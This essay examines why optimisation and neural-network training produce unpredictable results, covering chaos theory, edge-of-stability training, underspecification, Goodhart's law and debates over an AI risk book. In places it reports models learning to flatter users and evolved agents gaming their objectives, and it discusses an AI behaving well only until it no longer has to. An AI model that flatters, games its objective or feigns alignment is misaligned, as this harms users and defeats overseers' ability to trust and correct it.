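# Why optimisation processes can produce unpredictable outcomes

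## Optimisation, chaos and what it means to predict an outcome

An optimisation process searches among candidates for one that scores high on an objective. Natural selection and the training of a neural network are both examples. People who build an artificial optimisation process choose the objective and the search method, but they do not write the solution. Often they cannot predict what it will be, how it will act, or what its actions will lead to. Researchers give several explanations for this, some of which contradict each other.

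OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of the language model GPT-5.1. Staff eventually traced the increase to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a scoring signal meant to encourage playful, nerdy writing had also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and nobody had noticed. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other answers. Mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate outside the Nerdy setting, where the scoring signal never applied.

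### The basic terms

The objective is the score that the process raises or the loss that it lowers. At OpenAI it included a reward for nerdy style, which was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. In artificial evolution, where a program copies, varies and selects candidate designs, engineers call the objective a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot, for which the fitness function might be the distance it walks before it falls. The program would then breed from the controllers that took the robot furthest.

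A policy is the rule, learned or written, that a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. A program that plays an Atari game has a policy that maps the pixels on the screen to a move, and a chatbot's policy maps the conversation so far to the next piece of text.

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and gradient descent repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

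θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Training applies this rule over and over, each time to the result of the time before, and under some settings the repetition can itself become chaotic. Chance enters through the starting parameters and the order of the data. A single number, the random seed, fixes these chance elements, so that two runs with the same seed draw the same starting parameters and the same order.

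Large language models are first trained at length on broad data (pretraining), then more briefly on a particular task or behaviour (fine-tuning). Generalisation is how the trained model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. The goblins that appeared outside the Nerdy setting were an example of unplanned generalisation. OpenAI's explanation is that the model's creature-filled answers got into the data for later fine-tuning and strengthened the habit. The company found many such examples in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5.

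### Four things one may try to predict

Whether an outcome is predictable depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. This may be which solution the search will find, which actions that solution will take, what those actions will cause, or how often each kind of result will occur over many runs. A forecaster can predict one of these well and still be unable to predict another.

In one of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, so its outputs were easy to predict, but its design was not. The circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Thompson switched off elements that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but performance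 got worse, apparently because those elements had been affecting the rest through subtle electromagnetic coupling.

Conversely, someone can have the whole solution and still not know what it will do. A network's parameters contain its complete policy, but Lehman and colleagues note a standard result in computer science that the outcome of many programs cannot be worked out without running them. Running a program shows what it does only for the inputs tested.

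Even a fully visible action can have effects that nobody foresaw. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move absurdly far from the centre. Everyone could read the move. What mattered was its effect on the opposing programs, which enlarged their stored boards to take in the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match. (Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well in a way that its designers did not want.)

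Forecasting how often an outcome will occur over many runs is different from forecasting the outcome of a single run. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wanted to know whether evolution would arrive at the textbook design, in which each of two light sensors drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers towards the light. Often it did not, and some robots backed into the light while others reached it by spinning in lopsided loops. Watson and Ficici then found that the settings which produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance of settings and takes up a tiny part. Measuring those two regions beforehand would have given good grounds to expect many spinning robots, but no way to predict how the next run would end. An organisation that trains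 one large model and releases it needs to predict the outcome of that single run.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they show which kinds of surprise occur but very little about how often. The paper defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and warns that people tend to overestimate, after the event, how easy it was to foresee. Whether an outcome is unpredictable depends on the forecaster's information and computing power.

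### Lorenz's model

Chaos is the best-understood way in which a forecaster who knows the rules exactly can still fail. The standard example comes from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wanted to know whether very-long-range weather forecasting is feasible, but the system he solved is much simpler than the weather. It is a layer of fluid, warmer at the bottom than at the top, in which warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks. Three numbers describe its state: X is the intensity of the circulation, Y the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z the amount by which the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. They change over time according to three equations:

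dX/dt = σ(Y − X), dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ, dZ/dt = XY − bZ.

The constants σ, r and b describe the fluid, the heating and the shape of the circulating cells. Lorenz set them to 10, 28 and 8/3.

These equations are deterministic, so each state has exactly one future. Lorenz also showed that every path eventually enters a fixed, bounded region and stays there. He started the fluid close to rest and used a computer to calculate its motion step by step. After an early surge, the motion settled into regular swings that grew slowly until about step 1,650. From then on, the circulation reversed at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing in the same direction, sometimes after two, three or more. The heating was constant throughout, so the reversals were not caused by irregular outside forcing, which scientists had sometimes used to explain irregular flow.

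Lorenz explained, with hardly any mathematics, why such a system cannot be forecast far ahead. A path that stays in a bounded region must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If small differences always stayed small, the path after the second visit would stay close to the path after the first, and the system would repeat itself, at least approximately. In a system that never settles into repetition, small differences must therefore grow until almost identical starting states differ greatly, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions. Lorenz added qualifications about paths that have not yet settled down, and he described the numerical evidence for his three equations as strong but short of proof.

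Chaotic systems stretch neighbouring paths apart and fold them back into the same confined region, where they mix. Growth of errors alone does not make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. Errors grow exponentially, but so does the number, which never returns to where it was, and the result is not chaotic. Beyond stretching and folding, mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition of chaos, and every candidate the encyclopedia reviews has counterexamples or other drawbacks.

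### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost determined the height of the next, and he reduced this relation to a simple rule. The rule takes a number M between 0 and 1 and doubles it if it is below one half. If M is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Doubling stretches the range of values to twice its length, and the subtraction folds the upper half back onto the lower. An error of ε in the starting value doubles at each step, so it grows to 2ᵏε after k steps, as long as it remains small.

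The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which such a tiny difference grows:

error after time t ≈ initial error × e^(λt).

A positive λ means that errors grow exponentially on average, though they can shrink at individual steps. If an error doubles at each step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule under which an error grows by factors of 4 and 3, shrinks to a third of its size, then grows by factors of 4 and 2. Over the five steps it grows 32-fold, the same as if it had doubled each time. Lorenz's own system has regions where errors shrink, and forecasts made there are quite good.

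The prediction horizon T is the time after which the error is too large for the forecast to be of use. To find it, set the error equal to the largest one that the forecaster can tolerate and solve for the time:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Suppose the error doubles at each step, the first measurement is accurate to one millionth, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of one tenth. The error can then grow 100,000-fold before it reaches that limit. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, and dividing by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, gives about 17 steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about 10 steps.

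| Initial error | Steps until the error reaches one tenth |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 7 |
| One millionth | 17 |
| One billionth | 27 |
| One trillionth | 37 |

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe this as a logarithmic return on better measurement. The growth rate, λ, matters far more. Halving λ would double the horizon for the millionth-sized error to about 33 steps, a bigger gain than the thousandfold improvement in the instrument. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* makes the general point that λ basically determines the horizon, because the initial error and the tolerance affect it only logarithmically.

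The formula is only a rough guide. *Predictability*, a technical review, calls it "too naive" for realistic systems because growth rates fluctuate around their average and λ strictly describes only infinitesimal errors, whereas real measurements start with finite ones. According to *Predictability in the large*, the horizon may be unrelated to λ once errors are no longer tiny. A positive exponent is evidence that a horizon exists, but estimating how far away it is requires a closer study of the system.

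### Chaos, randomness and complexity

Unlike a random process, a chaotic system would retrace its path if it started again from exactly the same state. A series of coin tosses would come out differently. If a coin toss decides at each step whether a counter moves up or down, measuring the counter's starting position more precisely does not help to predict the tosses. More precise measurement does help to predict a chaotic system, but only slightly, as the table shows.

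Training combines chance with deterministic computation. The choice of seed supplies the element of chance, but once the seed is fixed, the random draws are as deterministic as Lorenz's equations. Any chaos would come from later training steps amplifying small differences.

A complex system has many interacting parts that adapt to one another, as traders do in a market or species in an ecosystem. Lorenz's model has three variables and no adaptation, so it is chaotic without being complex. Complex systems are hard to predict because their rules may change while a forecaster is relying on them. Another experiment in the collection by Lehman and colleagues shows this on a small scale. Robots with blue lights evolved to find food and avoid poison. In some cases, when robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to flash blue at the poison. A forecaster with a perfect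 record of what blue had meant so far would then have been wrong, for reasons that need not involve chaos.

### Why statistics can survive when the path does not

Lorenz's doubling rule also shows how a system can become impossible to predict from its measured starting point while its overall behaviour stays regular. If a large number of starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they remain evenly spread after each step. The values that land in any small interval come from two intervals half as wide, one in the lower half of the range and one in the upper half. Together, these two contain as many values as the small interval did before the step, so its share doesn't change. Almost any single path also covers the range evenly if followed for long enough. After a hundred steps, we can't say where a value is if we measured its start to one millionth, but we can say that it has a 30%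 chance of lying below 0.3.

The stretching that makes the path unpredictable also makes the long-run proportions independent of the starting point, and the folding keeps every path within the same range. Lorenz observed that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly although the details do not. Weather forecasters use this when they run a model from many slightly different starting states and count the results, so rain in 30% of the runs becomes a 30% chance of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "myth" that chaotic systems are unpredictable, because such forecasts are useful. That goes a little far, since a probability of rain doesn't tell us what the weather will be at a given place and hour.

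Simple chaotic systems often have regular statistics, but not always. Heninger and Johnson name two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how it started, so we can't learn about the other kinds from one long path. A training process that reached different kinds of solution from different seeds would loosely resemble the multistable case, though training normally stops instead of moving through the same states forever. To get its statistics, we would have to train many times with different seeds and count the outcomes, which takes little compute for a small network but a great deal for a large one.

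### The rival explanations

One explanation of why optimisation surprises people is that chaos amplifies differences too small to notice, either during training or in the world where the finished system acts. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the world limits the foresight of any intelligence. Another explanation is that many different solutions can score equally well on the objective yet behave differently elsewhere. Some writers attribute the difficulty to the resulting agent's ability, because a weaker observer cannot foresee its individual moves even when fairly sure what it will achieve. Others dispute the premise and hold that optimisation makes outcomes more regular, since pressure towards the same objective leads different starting points to similar results.

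## Two views of training: chaotic or regular

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI companies will not get the AI they train for. The blogger Zack M. Davis distinguishes two ways training might work. If it is regular, the resulting AI depends on the network's design and data according to principles that researchers can learn in advance. If it is chaotic, the resulting AI could vary wildly with the exact path of gradient descent. Davis thinks that much of the institute's case assumes chaos and that the evidence mostly supports regularity.

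### The argument from evolution

The book's fourth chapter, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, compares training to natural selection. In its example, which the blog post *i ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* retells, aliens who have studied human evolution try to predict what people will like to eat. They could work out that people crave fat and sugar, which supply energy, and perhaps salt. But this would not lead them to ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits the description at least as well. Sucralose would be even harder to predict, because it tastes sweet but supplies no energy, and energy was why a taste for sweet things helped our ancestors survive.

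*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online resource for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why selection produces such tastes. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts as part of a plan to survive and pass on its genes, but that takes a brain that understands winter. Squirrels had to survive winters without one, and a simple compulsion to hide nuts could evolve much more easily. Such instincts are brittle. For example, beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore visible leaks that people have silenced.

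Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score at that moment. In their account, training often rewarded language models for flattering the user, and the models acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, even when flattery harms a user at risk of psychosis. A much more capable AI would have new ways to satisfy its drives, as people did once they could manufacture sweeteners.

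### Variation and unpredictability

The book makes two separate claims about the result of training. The first is that the preferences of a powerful AI "might be chaotic enough" that training it twice would give two different results. In the second, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about as "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

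Either claim could be true without the other. A long calculation gives the same answer every time, but someone who has not done it may have no idea what it will be. The robots that Watson and Ficici evolved to drive towards a light differed from run to run, though a forecaster could have expected many of them to spin.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives two reasons why evolved traits are surprising, and each supports a different claim. The first is luck. An animal with a particular trait happened to survive and have many offspring, so a second run of evolution might have gone another way. The second is that selection shapes behaviour only indirectly. It favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and the result was a liking for sugar. Even if evolution produced that liking every time, sucralose would still surprise an observer who had never seen a chemical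 industry.

If training gives much the same result each time, developers can train a model, study it, change the data and try again. If results vary widely, even a thorough study of one model is a poor guide to the next. But repeatable training doesn't help much with behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody can create beforehand. The book is mainly about such conditions, in which an AI has far more power than it had in training.

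A commenter on the bear-fat post thinks that the aliens didn't try hard enough, and that most people who attempt the prediction do badly because they stop at the list of nutrients. An alien who also studied how people respond to cold and texture might have come closer to predicting ice cream. This is a good objection to the claim that the outcome is unpredictable in principle. It is a weaker objection to the claim that engineers can't predict the outcome in advance, because they may not have the necessary knowledge before they train the system.

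### A chaotic optimiser with one parameter

Gradient descent can certainly be chaotic, even with a single parameter x. Take the loss

f(x) = x³/3 − x²/2.

Its slope is x² − x, which is zero at x = 0, the top of a small hill, and at x = 1, the bottom of a valley. One step of size η gives

x → x − η(x² − x) = (1 + η)x − ηx².

If we write y = ηx/(1 + η), the rule becomes

y → (1 + η) y (1 − y).

This is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. Textbooks write it as y → ry(1 − y), and here r = 1 + η. For step sizes η up to 3, a path that starts between x = 0 and x = (1 + η)/η stays in that range. A path that starts outside it diverges to minus infinity, where this loss decreases without bound.

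Near the bottom of the valley, each step multiplies the error x − 1 by about 1 − η, so the error shrinks if η is between 0 and 2. Convergence is especially fast at η = 1 because each step squares the error. For example, a path that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.75, then 0.94, then 0.996.

At η = 2.2 the multiplier is −1.2, so near the minimum each step overshoots by more than the last. Further out, the curvature of the loss limits the growth, and x ends up alternating between about 0.75 and 1.16. With larger steps, the two values become four at about η = 2.45, then eight, and so on. This process, called period doubling, leads to chaos from about η = 2.57.

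At η = 3, a path from 0.5 goes to 1.25, 0.31, 0.96, 1.08, 0.82, 1.26 and 0.27, and never settles. Setting y = 3x/4 and writing y as sin²θ shows why. The rule becomes y → 4y(1 − y), and 4 sin²θ cos²θ equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ. This is Lorenz's doubling rule in another form, with the same Lyapunov exponent of ln 2. An error of one millionth in the starting angle grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, which makes the forecast useless. For almost every starting point, though, the angles spread out evenly in the long run, so y averages 1/2 and x averages 2/3.

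| Step size η | Long-run behaviour of x | Average x | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settles at 1 | 1 | −0.167 |
| 2.2 | Alternates between 0.75 and 1.16 | 0.95 | −0.146 |
| 3 | Chaotic between 0 and 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.086 |

At η = 3 the loss gets, on average, only about half as far below the hilltop as it could.

A chaotic path doesn't always make the final result unpredictable. If we cut the step size from 3 to 1 after a hundred steps, x converges to 1 from wherever it is, because there is only one valley.

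*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses the loss (x² − 1)²/4, a much simplified model of a deep network with two valleys, whose minima are at −1 and 1. As the step size grows, the path again goes from a fixed point through period doubling to chaos, which begins at a step size of about 1.30. Above about 1.60, the path can also cross from one valley to the other. If we then cut the step size far enough, x settles in whichever valley it is in at that moment, so chaos can determine which minimum it reaches.

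### The edge of stability

The same route to chaos also appears in ordinary statistical methods. *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) analyses it in quadratic regression, and *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) analyses it in logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In one comparison in the second paper, a run that started from large parameter values ended in a cycle of two values, while a run that started from small ones ended in a cycle of eight.

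A neural network's parameters can move in many directions, and researchers call the curvature of the loss in the most sharply curved direction the sharpness. In a standard calculation that treats the valley as a parabola, gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. In the one-parameter example, the curvature at the minimum is 1, so the limit is η = 2.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the sharpness of real networks rises during training until it reaches this limit, about 2/η, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. When the experimenters reduced the step size, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues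 (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves the same way.

Training can oscillate at the edge of stability without being chaotic, and its general course may still be quite predictable. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) averages out the oscillations and derives an equation for the smoothed path. The paper reports that this equation predicts the long-term course of training with high numerical accuracy for a range of networks, even though the exact path is hard to analyse.

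Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, looked for the period-doubling sequence from the one-parameter case in a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. He trained it with 56 step sizes and repeated the series with three seeds, using all the data at every step to avoid sampling noise. At the smallest step sizes, the loss alternated up and down as it slowly fell. With larger steps the oscillation became irregular, and eventually training diverged (the loss blew up). Farid could not resolve cycles longer than two steps, so he doesn't claim to have seen the full sequence.

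He also measured how fast small differences grew in 26 of the runs that did train. Over two steps, the growth factor was between 0.9998 and 1.019, which he calls neutral or weakly chaotic. At the top of that range, a difference doubles about every 74 steps, compared with every step in the one-parameter case. This is slow, but training runs are long, and if the growth continued at that rate, a difference would become a million times larger in about 1,500 steps.

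Evidence from larger language models concerns the edge of stability, not chaos directly. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied the pretraining of models with up to 787 million parameters. At many points in training, a slightly larger step size would have made a parabola-based approximation diverge but would have hardly changed real training. This edge appeared in most settings, but it disappeared when the step size became small enough, for example after developers had lowered it late in training, or when each step used too little data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, tested Muon, a newer training method, on models with up to a billion parameters. A generalised measure of sharpness still levelled off, though other parts of the standard picture did not hold.

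### Where tiny differences decide the result

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent can be chaotic with many parameters. In the simplest version of their problem, gradient descent looks for two numbers whose product is a given target. If the target is 1, both (1, 1) and (10, ⅒) are solutions. For almost every starting point, they calculate the largest step size at which gradient descent converges. Close to that limit, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can lead to a solution with much larger parameters, so measuring the starting point more precisely does not help predict the solution. If the loss also penalises large parameters, as is common, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that don't becomes a fractal, a shape with fine structure at every scale.

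But all these solutions have the same product, so a system that used only the product would behave identically even if no one could predict which pair it would end up with. Liang and Montúfar also trained a three-layer network to tell apart two classes of small photographs, keeping the starting parameters fixed and varying the step size. Up to a certain step size, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve. Beyond it, the sharpness became erratic and could take almost any value below 2/η. The experiment did not measure whether the networks also differed in how they classified new photographs.

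Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found a similar boundary in a network with 16 hidden units. He gave the two layers separate step sizes and mapped which combinations succeeded, testing almost 17 million for each image. The border between success and failure kept showing new detail as he magnified it more than ten billion times. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, did the same with a transformer of 95,973 parameters that learned to predict letters in Shakespeare, and found a stable region surrounded by an irregular border. Even a simple loss can produce this kind of border, according to *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024), if it has small added ripples that are rough enough to create extra dips.

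These borders separate training runs that work from runs that fail, and a developer can see that a run has failed and start again. They are only weak evidence that two successful runs would produce systems with different preferences. They may still matter in practice because, according to Sohl-Dickstein, the best-performing settings are typically near the edge of instability.

The one-parameter example is even weaker evidence about large networks. It has a single valley and a constant step size, while developers of large models usually lower the step size towards the end of training and draw a random sample of the data at each step. The example proves that an optimiser can be chaotic, but experiments that repeat or perturb training are needed to find out whether chaos in a large model's training changes what the finished model does. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network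 trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024) reports such an experiment on a network with 83 parameters.

### The case for regular training

Davis concedes that nobody could have settled the question from first principles. Someone in 2006 who read a description of gradient descent on random samples might reasonably have guessed that the outcome would be unpredictable. Davis thinks later experiments suggest that it is predictable.

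Felix Draxler and colleagues (2018) trained networks separately and then found continuous paths between their final parameters along which the loss stayed low. The separate runs had therefore not ended in isolated valleys, each of which might have had its own way of generalising. Luca Moschella and colleagues (2022) compared latent spaces, the internal coordinates in which networks represent their inputs. Separately trained networks had learned much the same space, apart from differences such as rotation, and one network could use another's representations without extra training.

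I think Moschella's result is the more relevant of the two. Every network along a low-loss path does well on the data used to measure the loss, but two of them could still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Shared representations are more closely related to behaviour, although two systems can represent the world in the same way and use that representation for different ends.

To explain how such regularity is possible, Davis turns to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks are like this. If we swap two hidden units along with all their connections, the list of parameters changes but the function doesn't. Roughly, the theory predicts that learning favours solutions surrounded by a large volume of settings that do almost equally well, and these tend to be simpler functions. (Its main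 theorems are about an idealised form of statistical learning, so applying them to gradient descent takes a further argument.)

Davis uses this against a common argument for pessimism. The argument is that very many networks would behave properly in training, and most of them don't resemble what the programmers had in mind, so the programmers will probably get something else. Davis replies that this counts parameter settings when it should count behaviours. If most settings compute similar functions, we can infer little from their number about how many kinds of behaviour are possible. He adds that he isn't an expert on the theory and doesn't want to rely on it too heavily.

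A solution that takes up a lot of room need not be the intended one, however, as Watson and Ficici's spinning robots show.

Davis's other main argument is about training on AI feedback. Developers often train a chatbot on ratings of its answers. These ratings used to come from people, but in methods such as constitutional AI a language model supplies them, guided by written principles. If training gave unpredictable results, Davis argues, letting one trained model judge another's training would be reckless, and it would be hard to see how the method could work. It does work, and he says it works better than human ratings. Optimists explain this by saying the model had already learned the intended concepts from human text during pretraining. Davis takes that explanation seriously but worries about what happens if developers optimise too hard against the learned concept.

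This seems to me a good argument against extreme unpredictability. If small accidents of training regularly gave chatbots wildly different aims, companies could not sell them as dependable products. The argument is much less informative about rare situations, or about systems far more powerful than their judges, because most of the successes are on everyday requests. A result can also have a traceable cause in training and still surprise everyone, as the goblins in OpenAI's models did.

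A similar issue comes up with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Davis cites work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who showed that these errors often arise because classifiers use patterns that help to identify the object but that people don't notice. For Davis, this is training responding to real structure in the data. One reply is that he is right about this, but that designers may still get an unexpected result every time they train an AI if it conforms to all the regularities in its data, including those they can't see. On this view, the result can't be foreseen even if training isn't chaotic.

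### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubts the book's argument because the same reasoning would also apply to our descendants. As he paraphrases the argument, knowing that selection or training produced a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in new circumstances. It follows that we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, and the argument adds that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. Hanson replies that our descendants will also change through selection and through culture, which is itself a kind of training. By the same reasoning, we couldn't predict what they would want, and any small group of people should expect the changed majority to kill it.

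Some people answered Hanson that AI may change much faster than human descendants would, or that human desires are less pliable. He replies that culture can also change values quickly and makes people very pliable. He doesn't see why speed in clock time should matter, rather than speed relative to the events the creatures live through.

A comment under his review instead distinguishes informed changes from random ones, using car engines as an example. Most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine ruins it. People who understand engines and want the car to run can change the design safely, while random changes to the blueprint will break it. On this view, our descendants may keep what we value because the people who raise them share those values and choose what to pass on.

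The engine comparison is a good reply to Hanson only if training is more like making random changes than like engineering, and Davis disputes that it is. The data and the objective steer training, so it isn't random, but its designers don't choose each change knowing what it will do. Hanson objects to the claim that we can predict "nothing at all" from past training. The book's online resources don't go that far, since they attribute models' flattery to the rewards given for it. Hanson also doubts that all human influence has to come early, because people might keep observing and rewarding an AI's behaviour for a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently capable AI could behave well until it no longer had to.

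### Whether today's regularity will last

Davis considers pretraining on human writing a great help for making AI safe, because developers can apply gradient descent to examples of what people value without having to define it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward, offers less protection. As AIs gain more of their ability from reinforcement learning and less from pretraining, he expects developers to become more likely to specify the wrong reward, eventually with fatal results.

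The regularities he cites come largely from networks that learned to match existing data. With heavy reinforcement learning, a system's actions determine much of the data it learns from next, so an early difference between two runs could affect all the later data, which would be a reason to expect more variation. The outcome Davis himself worries about doesn't depend on variation between runs. He compares it to a scenario that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls "you get what you measure", in which AI systems pursue the measurable targets people set for them at the expense of what people want. Every run might then end in the same way, and developers could foresee it only if they knew beforehand how their measure would differ from what they wanted.

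## The view that the objective leaves the outcome open

Some researchers attribute unexpected outcomes to the objective itself. An objective covers only part of what its designers want, and the search determines the rest, whatever they would prefer. This does not require chaos, and the same unexpected outcome can occur on every run.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink marks around lesions doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a network with the best possible score on such photographs would have to use the marks. That network would be much less useful in a clinic where it examined the skin before any doctor had marked it, and retraining it with another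 random seed would produce the same fault.

In that case the objective was a proxy, and the search raised the score on that proxy without doing what the designers wanted. An objective can also leave the outcome open when many solutions score equally well on it but differ in ways it does not measure.

### Many solutions with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic from its early stages. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference.

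Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. A transmission rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days fits the data, and so does a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days, because 0.2 − 1/10 and 0.6 − 1/2 both equal 0.1. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and only about 1.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and got a wide variety of forecasts by changing only the starting value for the number of infectious days. A programmer who always used the same starting value would get the same forecast every time and see no sign that other forecasts were also consistent with the data.

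The same thing happens in large networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

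They also made 100 versions of the language model BERT, from five pretraining runs, and fine-tuned them to score how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. Their associations between professions and gender varied much more. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

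The ResNet runs also had much in common. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while changing the seed typically moved the result by two or three. Anyone who had tested one copy on pixelated photographs could have predicted fairly well how the others would do. Ties between solutions are a bigger problem when designers need to know the faults of a particular model. In another experiment, two networks screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Their probabilities were similarly reliable for four familiar types of camera, but clearly differed in reliability for a fifth type absent from training.

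Designers can break ties by adding information. Epidemiologists, for example, estimate D from studies of patients and β from data on how often people meet. This works for properties somebody has thought to measure.

### Goodhart's law

People who rely on a proxy run into Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

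*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to extreme conditions in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings stop tracking wind damage.

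Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the system breaks the link between measure and goal. Someone who builds many windmills at a windy site may slow the wind there, and a teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without improving students' learning. Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with their own goals. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

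### Choosing the best of n

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each candidate has a true value V and an error E. The two are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search sees only the proxy score

U = V + E,

draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest U. Since V and E have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

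expected V, given that U = u, is u/2.

The share changes if the error varies more or less than the true value, V. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for the share as the variance of V divided by the sum of both variances.

The standard deviation of U is √2. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Its true value averages half of that, 1.09.

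| Candidates (n) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

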